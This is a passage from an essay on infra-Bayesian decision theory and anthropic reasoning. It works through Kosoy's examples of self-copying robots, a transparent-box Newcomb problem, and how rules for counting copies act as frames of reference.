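I think it fails if robots can delete themselves, which her definition permits because a robot may have no successors. Suppose each robot becomes two at every step, one that sees heads and gets a reward of 1, and one that sees tails and gets nothing. A robot that has just seen heads can press a button that deletes it. If no robot ever presses, the average reward is 1/2 per step. But the adversary can guess that they always press. Every surviving robot in the simulation has then seen only tails, except perhaps at the last step. The agent therefore keeps seeing tails, so it never gets the chance to leave the button alone and never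 reaches Nirvana. Its worst-case average reward is close to 0 whatever its policy.

The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor puts $1 million in one box only if the agent, on seeing it there, would leave the $1,000 in the other. The adversary guesses that the agent would take both, so the agent finds the first box empty and can't prove the guess wrong. *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* finds that the agent then takes the $1,000, although a better policy would have earned $1 million. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the problem goes away over many rounds. A button that sometimes failed should solve the robots' problem in the same way, because some of the survivors would then have seen heads.

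### Counting rules as frames of reference

So far, a "random robot" has meant one drawn from the population with each robot equally likely. Kosoy suggests that any other fixed weighting of the robots should work just as well. A theory of knowledge then doesn't have to decide how to count minds. Different counting rules are different "frames of reference", and an agent can be rational in all of them at once.

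The second example helps to explain this apparent paradox. One rule gives every robot equal weight. Another makes two robots that come from a doubling share the weight of the robot they came from, much as quantum branches do. Suppose each win is worth 1, action *a* subtracts 0.1, and *b* subtracts nothing. The robots spend a long trial period tossing with *c*, and follow each toss with *a* half the time and *b* the other half. Each robot then sticks to whichever action has gone better in its own memory.

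| Counting rule | Average result with *a* | Average result with *b* | What a typical robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot counts equally | 0.57 | 0.33 | *a* |
| Doubled robots share their weight | 0.40 | 0.50 | *b* |

Both kinds of robot exist in the same population and run the same program, but they have seen different things. For instance, after 100 rounds of *c* followed by *a*, robots that remember 55 wins or fewer make up about 1% of the population on average, but they have about 86% of the weight under the second rule. Under each rule, the robots with most of the weight have learned what is best by that rule. Each robot learns from its own memory, so it doesn't need to know which rule is correct.

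(Simple trial and error is enough here because the copying comes right after the toss. Kosoy's adversary is meant for environments where the effect of later actions is harder to trace.)

The frames don't resolve Wei Dai's question about torture. If you make nine copies who will be spared and count everyone equally, the share tortured is one in ten. If the nine copies see exactly the same things and you count each history once, the share is one in two, and making more such copies doesn't lower it. Someone copied many times could learn to predict well under either rule. But you have to decide whether to pay for the nine copies before the copying, and you can't use a record of correct predictions to choose which average to care about, which in Armstrong's terms is a choice of whom to care about.

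### Counting robots in a theory that can't count copies

Kosoy stipulates the number of robots in the 2020 model. This seems to conflict with IBP, which does not count copies that share a history.

The first example needs no adjustment after the change. A robot in state 1 becomes two robots that see different things, so no two robots ever have the same history, and counting histories gives the same shares as counting robots.

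The second example is harder because *a* turns one robot into two with exactly the same memory. IBP would count those two as one, which seems to remove the effect, but they soon have different histories because they then take action *c* and toss separate coins. Kosoy doesn't discuss this, but we can repeat her calculation, counting each distinct history once. Suppose the robots alternate between *c* and *a*, starting from a single robot. The table compares the average numbers of distinct histories with each result on the first toss.

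| Further rounds since the first *c* and *a* | Share of histories in which the first toss gave 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.64 |

The share keeps rising towards 2/3, the figure Kosoy gets by counting robots. Two robots that start out identical will nearly always end up with separate descendants, because few pairs of descendants keep getting the same results. An IBP agent could therefore see the same Newcomb-like dependence on later actions, but with a delay. If the two robots always got the same results from *c*, they would never diverge, and the share would stay at 1/2.

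Counting each history once is a way of weighting robots, so on Kosoy's account it would be one more frame of reference, and the two ideas are compatible as far as counting goes. Her robots live in a simple made-up environment, where someone has already decided what counts as a robot and how many there are, whereas an IBP agent first has to work out from physics where its program runs. She told AXRP that physicalism isn't needed for questions that can be studied in a simple made-up environment, but that it helps with questions about the prior, including anthropic reasoning.

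The robots' goal still conflicts with the original version of IBP. They try to raise the *average* reward in a late population, and the easiest way to do that can be to remove the unlucky. If every robot splits into a winner and a loser, and the losers delete themselves, the average rises from 1/2 to 1. Under the monotonicity principle, an IBP agent can never gain by ending a copy's life, so the original theory can't represent the robots' goal even when all their histories differ. Ogren's version of IBP can represent it, because it lets an agent average over its distinct histories, but the agent would then have the same reason to delete its losing copies.
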